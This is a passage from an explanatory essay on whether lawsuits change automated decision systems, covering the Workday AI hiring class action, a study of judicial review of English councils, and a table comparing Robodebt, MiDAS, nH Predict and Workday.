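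More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which it said could include millions of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says that two companies built the three features at issue and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

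Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. An applicant can hardly prove alone that it scored them, because only Workday and the employer know which features were on. Drivers in Amsterdam had the same problem when they needed Uber's records to show that software had made the decision.

If Mobley wins, Workday might change a tool that thousands of employers use, which would correct far more decisions than suing one employer could. But Workday could also leave the tool alone and give employers more control over its settings, to look less like their agent. Applicants would then have to start again by challenging the employers. After almost four years, no court has decided whether the software discriminates, and the lawsuit is not known to have changed the software or got anyone a job.

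### Whether being sued improves later decisions

The cases so far are famous, so they may be unusual. In *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change*, Platt, Sunkin and Calvo (2009) looked for a general pattern among English local authorities. They studied judicial review, in which a judge checks whether a public body acted lawfully. A claimant who wins normally gets a new decision and no compensation, so the authority pays little beyond its legal costs.

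The study covered 149 authorities from 2002 to 2005. It compared the number of challenges filed against each authority each year with its official performance rating, from zero to four stars. The average authority faced five challenges a year, though one faced 103 in 2002. The statistical model adjusted for factors including deprivation, population and the type of authority.

Authorities with more challenges had lower ratings. This was probably not because lawyers were stirring up cases, since the number of publicly funded law firms nearby made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for local population. Among authorities with the same number of challenges, those whose number had risen since the previous year had higher ratings. The researchers cautiously interpreted this as a sign that an unusual burst of litigation pushes authorities to improve.

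The second result is weaker than it looks. On the model's underlying scale, and leaving out the other factors, an authority's performance is

−0.0508 × (this year's challenges) + 0.0316 × (this year's challenges − last year's challenges)

which is the same as

−0.0192 × (this year's challenges) − 0.0316 × (last year's challenges)

In this model, an authority with ten legal challenges this year and five last year therefore gets a higher rating than one with ten in both years. The extra five challenges may have led it to improve, or it may have been the better authority all along and so faced only five the year before. If legal challenges led to better ratings a year later, more challenges last year should go with a higher rating this year, but in this model they go with a lower one.

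Platt and colleagues also caution that something else, such as a new chief executive, might have raised both the number of challenges and the rating, and that it is unclear how long a lawsuit takes to change an authority. They add that the ratings are a disputed measure of quality and that authorities could manipulate them. None of the challenges was specifically about software.

Their 42 interviews, mostly with council officials, are more informative about how a ruling can change later decisions. In 2005 a judge found that Caerphilly council in Wales had failed a teenager who had left a young offender institution, and he set out in detail what councils must do in such cases. Staff found the criticism harsh and thought the judge did not understand how hard it was to help someone who refused to cooperate. But they later credited the ruling with better care plans, and Welsh councils held a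 conference the next year to discuss how to comply.

Many officials said they wanted to obey the law, and some welcomed rulings that settled what they owed people or helped them get a larger budget. This gives a public body a reason to change even when it could ignore a claimant without consequence, a reason that the game between a driver and a platform leaves out. But Robodebt's managers also worked for a public body, and they ignored at least 424 tribunal decisions.

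### What the corrected systems had in common

| System | First legal challenge | Change to the system | Latest compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Tribunal rulings from 2016 | November 2019 | June 2026 |
| MiDAS | Lawsuit in April 2015 | August 2015 | January 2024 |
| nH Predict | Lawsuit in November 2023 | None known | None |
| Workday's screening tools | Lawsuit in February 2023 | None known | None |

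Both governments changed their systems more than six years before the courts approved the latest compensation, so those payments cannot have caused the changes. Fear of having to pay may have contributed. The two companies, whose cases are newer, have not had to pay anything yet.

Robodebt, MiDAS and Caerphilly's care plans changed after people challenged the general practice as well as the facts of one case. Amato's lawyers attacked income averaging itself, so a ruling for her would have undermined hundreds of thousands of other debts. The department had ended earlier challenges by correcting the individual cases, but that stopped working once a claimant kept going in a court whose rulings were public. Each deployer was also able to make the change itself. Australia could stop averaging incomes, Michigan could stop accusing people automatically, and Caerphilly could write better plans.

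A case against the London borough of Hillingdon had most of these features but achieved much less. In 2003 a court ruled that councils had to keep supporting young people who had arrived as unaccompanied child asylum seekers until they turned 21, or longer if they stayed in full-time education. The ruling was public and clear, and it bound councils across the country. But the money came from central government, and councils said it was not enough. Many moved the young people into the correct legal category without significantly improving their support, and some appear not to have responded at all. Councils lobbied for more money, and Hillingdon eventually took the government to court and lost.
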